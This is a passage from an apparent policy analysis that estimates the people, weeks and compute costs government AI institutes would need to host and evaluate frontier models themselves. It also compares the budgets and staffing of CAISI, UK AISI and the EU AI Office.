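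The low end assumes that the container starts on the first machine and that the developer supplies reference outputs. The high end allows for slow file imports on an isolated network and for a model with no published scores, in which case the team and the developer must agree on what counts as a match.

If the developer sends no working stack, or one for other chips, the estimate rises to 8 to 15 people for 16 to 40 weeks. Sixteen weeks is close to the three or four months between delivery and announcement at Los Alamos, and twice the time it took to build vLLM's first version for TPUs. Forty weeks allows for a team that has to write reference code from documents and wait for answers. No published source directly supports the 40-week figure, and a good coding model might shorten the work.

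This team could debug on one node with a tiny version of the model and rent the full cluster of 16 to 32 accelerators only for the last 4 to 12 weeks.

The costs are based on assumed rates of $6,000 per person-week (about $312,000 a year, including overheads) and $6 per hour for each B300 accelerator. Engineers from an AI developer would probably cost more, and civil servants less.

| | Open-weight, public engine | Closed, developer's containers for the same chips | Closed, no working stack or different chips |
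|---|---|---|---|
| People (estimate) | 2 | 4–8 | 8–15 |
| Weeks (estimate) | 1–3 | 4–10 | 16–40 |
| Accelerators (estimate) | 8 | 16–32 | 8, then 16–32 |
| Accelerator-hours (calculated) | 1,300–4,000 | 11,000–54,000 | 32,000–118,000 |
| Staff cost (calculated) | $12,000–36,000 | $96,000–480,000 | $0.8–3.6 million |
| Rented compute (calculated) | $8,000–24,000 | $65,000–320,000 | $0.2–0.7 million |
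| Total (calculated) | $20,000–60,000 | $160,000–800,000 | $1.0–4.3 million |

In the closed cases, staff cost more than machines, and the difference is largest for the team without a working stack. That team spends most of its time on one node while engineers look for faults.

### Which assumption matters most

A middle estimate for the hardest case is 11 people for 28 weeks, with one node throughout and 32 accelerators for the last eight weeks. That comes to $2.3 million. The table shows the total when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

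| Assumption changed | Values tried | Total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies a working stack for the team's chips | 6 people, 7 weeks, 24 accelerators | $0.4 million |
| Duration | 16 or 40 weeks | $1.4 or 3.2 million |
| People | 8 or 15 | $1.8 or 3.0 million |
| Size of the full cluster | 16 or 128 accelerators | $2.2 or 3.1 million |
| Rent for a B300 | $4 or $10 an hour | $2.2 or 2.7 million |

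The total depends most on what the developer delivers. A working stack cuts the cost by more than four-fifths and the time by three-quarters. A fourfold error in estimating the model's size changes the cost by about a third, because the cluster runs at full size for only eight weeks.

These figures are rough, and the order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers. The order would change if the team had to buy its machines or reserve the full cluster from the first day. Reserving all 32 accelerators for 28 weeks would cost about $900,000, nearly twice as much as the staged plan.

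A government negotiating with a developer should therefore focus on getting the engine and the engineers' time. Two developer engineers on site for a month would cost about $50,000 at the assumed rate and could save the government several months.

### Renting and buying the hardware

Hyperstack charges $2.00 an hour for an H100 at its Spot rate, which applies to spare machines that the company can take back at any time. At that rate, the 32 H100s that hold K3 cost $64 an hour, or about $46,700 for a 730-hour month. When Hyperstack deletes or reclaims a machine, the data on its disk is lost, so the team has to download the weights again. A government with a closed model would need reserved machines, which cost more.

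If a B300 costs $6, as assumed, a B200 would cost about $4.30 at the price ratio Umans gives. Prices vary with contract length and availability, so the table gives a range.

| Machine | Per accelerator-hour | Per month of 730 hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | $2.00 | $46,700 | Hyperstack's Spot price |
| 8 B300s, low | $4 | $23,400 | Assumption |
| 8 B300s, middle | $6 | $35,000 | Assumption |
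| 8 B300s, high | $10 | $58,400 | Assumption |

One B300 node would cost as much as the 32 H100s if each B300 cost $8 an hour, and even then it would be far better value. On the H100s, Hyperstack measured 5.8 tokens per second for one request to K3 and a total of 14.0 for four simultaneous requests. At 14.0 tokens per second, a million output tokens take about 20 hours and cost about $1,270. At the speed Umans measured with 16 requests, a B300 node at $48 an hour produces a million output tokens for about $24.

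The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the chips, because Hyperstack used cards with slower links, ordinary Ethernet between its nodes and only four requests at a time. It presents the set-up as one for evaluation and correctness work, not for throughput. That description is roughly right for checking a copy. If each answer takes 5,000 tokens, one pass through GPQA-Diamond would take 20 hours, and eight passes would take nearly a week. The cluster would be far too slow for agent tasks. If each of CAISI's 285 capture-the-flag tasks used its full budget on output, the set would take about 236 days, compared with six on the B300 node.

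*Buying.* The time after which a purchase becomes cheaper than renting is:

months = purchase price ÷ (monthly rent − monthly running cost)

If a server with eight B300s costs $500,000, and power, cooling and space cost $5,000 a month, buying becomes cheaper than renting at $6 per GPU-hour after about 17 months of continuous use. The break-even point is about 9 months at $10 and 27 months at $4. No first experiment lasts that long, so buying makes sense only for an institute that expects to use the server continuously for many models.

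An isolated site may have to buy its servers, because few cloud companies can rent out machines inside a classified building. Four such servers would cost $2 million, and an unclassified duplicate of one would cost another $500,000. The total of $2.5 million would be three times the highest total for a closed model with a working stack. Institutes that need to do classified work should probably look for machines that another agency already owns.

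After the first experiment, running costs matter more. At $48 an hour, one run of CAISI's capture-the-flag set costs between $1,300 and $6,900, depending on how much output each attempt produces and how well the prefix cache works. With ten times the token budget, the same set would cost between $13,000 and $69,000. UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

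Self-hosting does not save money on a few evaluations. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro lists the developer's prices per million tokens as $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for repeated input and $3.48 for output. If all 285 attempts ran for 194 turns, as in the earlier example, the whole set would cost about $450 through DeepSeek's service. A government pays more to run its own copy in order to get control and secrecy.

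### What the institutes have

The three bodies most likely to attempt this work differ greatly in size.

| | Staff | Money | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's, according to Transformer | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan | Rented cloud GPUs |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public compute |
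| EU AI Office | Over 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Part of the Commission's budget | The law points to the provider's own machines |

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. AP puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts it closer to one-sixth because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

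Several proposals would raise the budget. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that the need is closer to $100 million. An article in Just Security argues that $60 million would pay for a robust testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

CAISI's annual appropriation would cover any one of the three cases. The open-weight case would take less than 1% of it, a closed model with a working stack between 2% and 8%, and the hardest case between 10% and 43%. At 43%, a single model would displace most of CAISI's other work.

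Staffing is the tighter limit. If Transformer's ratio holds for technical staff, CAISI has around thirty technical staff, and a team of 11 would take about a third of them for half a year. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, but they are evaluators and researchers. An institute of that size probably has few people who write kernels.

The US AI testing agency's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director four days into the job, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AP reported in November that the head of the parent agency was acting director and that staff had left. Such turnover is more likely to disrupt a project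 that runs for most of a year than a three-week evaluation.

*UK AISI.* The British institute is the best placed of the three. It has enough technical staff to lend 11 without stopping its other work, and the middle estimate of $2.3 million is under 3% of its yearly funding, at about $1.33 to the pound. The government has since announced another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and the October budget confirmed it, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's yearly funding by about 60%.

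The sum makes its priority access to public compute look more directly useful than it is. Those machines are shared research computers, and a developer might refuse to put its weights on them. Their chips and networks may also differ from those the developer's engine was built for, as Venado's did.

Counts of the EU AI Office's relevant staff vary with the date and the definition. Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates frontier models. A team of 11 would be nearly a third of that unit, which also has to enforce the law.

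Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* expects the Commission to add about 40 posts in 2027 across two enforcement units that together employ 71 people. Outside estimates of the need are much higher. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites the AI researcher Théophile Touzet for a figure of about 35 people working on the strongest models, and says that the work will probably take more than 150 and that rigid EU pay slows hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030.

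Those figures are for supervision in general, not for running models. The EU's rules suit testing on the provider's machines, so the AI Office may never need the largest of the three teams.

### What CAISI's record proves

CAISI has shown that a government institute can run frontier-scale models. With a budget of $10 million to $15 million, it ran checked copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and completed a broad set of tests on each within weeks. Its costs for serving the models are not public, but at the estimated $20,000 to $60,000 for a first experiment, an institute of that size could plausibly run several a year.

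The record is much weaker evidence for closed models. DeepSeek and Z.ai had published their models' weights, templates, recommended settings and scores to compare against, and public engines could run both models. CAISI worked on cloud machines with an internet connection, so its engineers could download a fix within minutes. A closed model on an isolated network could lack all these advantages, and CAISI has not publicly shown that it can work without them.

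CAISI tests closed models without running them itself. For the GLM-5.2 report, it accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it needed no weights, engine or cluster of its own. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had system-level safeguards switched off and are not available to the public. This let it measure the models' capabilities with fewer refusals, which is one of the main reasons for wanting deeper access.

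UK AISI has also had more visible results from such access than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that an institute's money and staff limit what it learns even when the developer does all the hosting.

A rehearsal would replace many of these estimates with measurements. A developer could give CAISI or UK AISI an older closed model, whose theft would do less harm than that of a current model, along with its containers and reference outputs. The rehearsal would take six people seven weeks and cost about $0.4 million, including the machines. The institute would learn how long the hand-over takes before it had to do one urgently.
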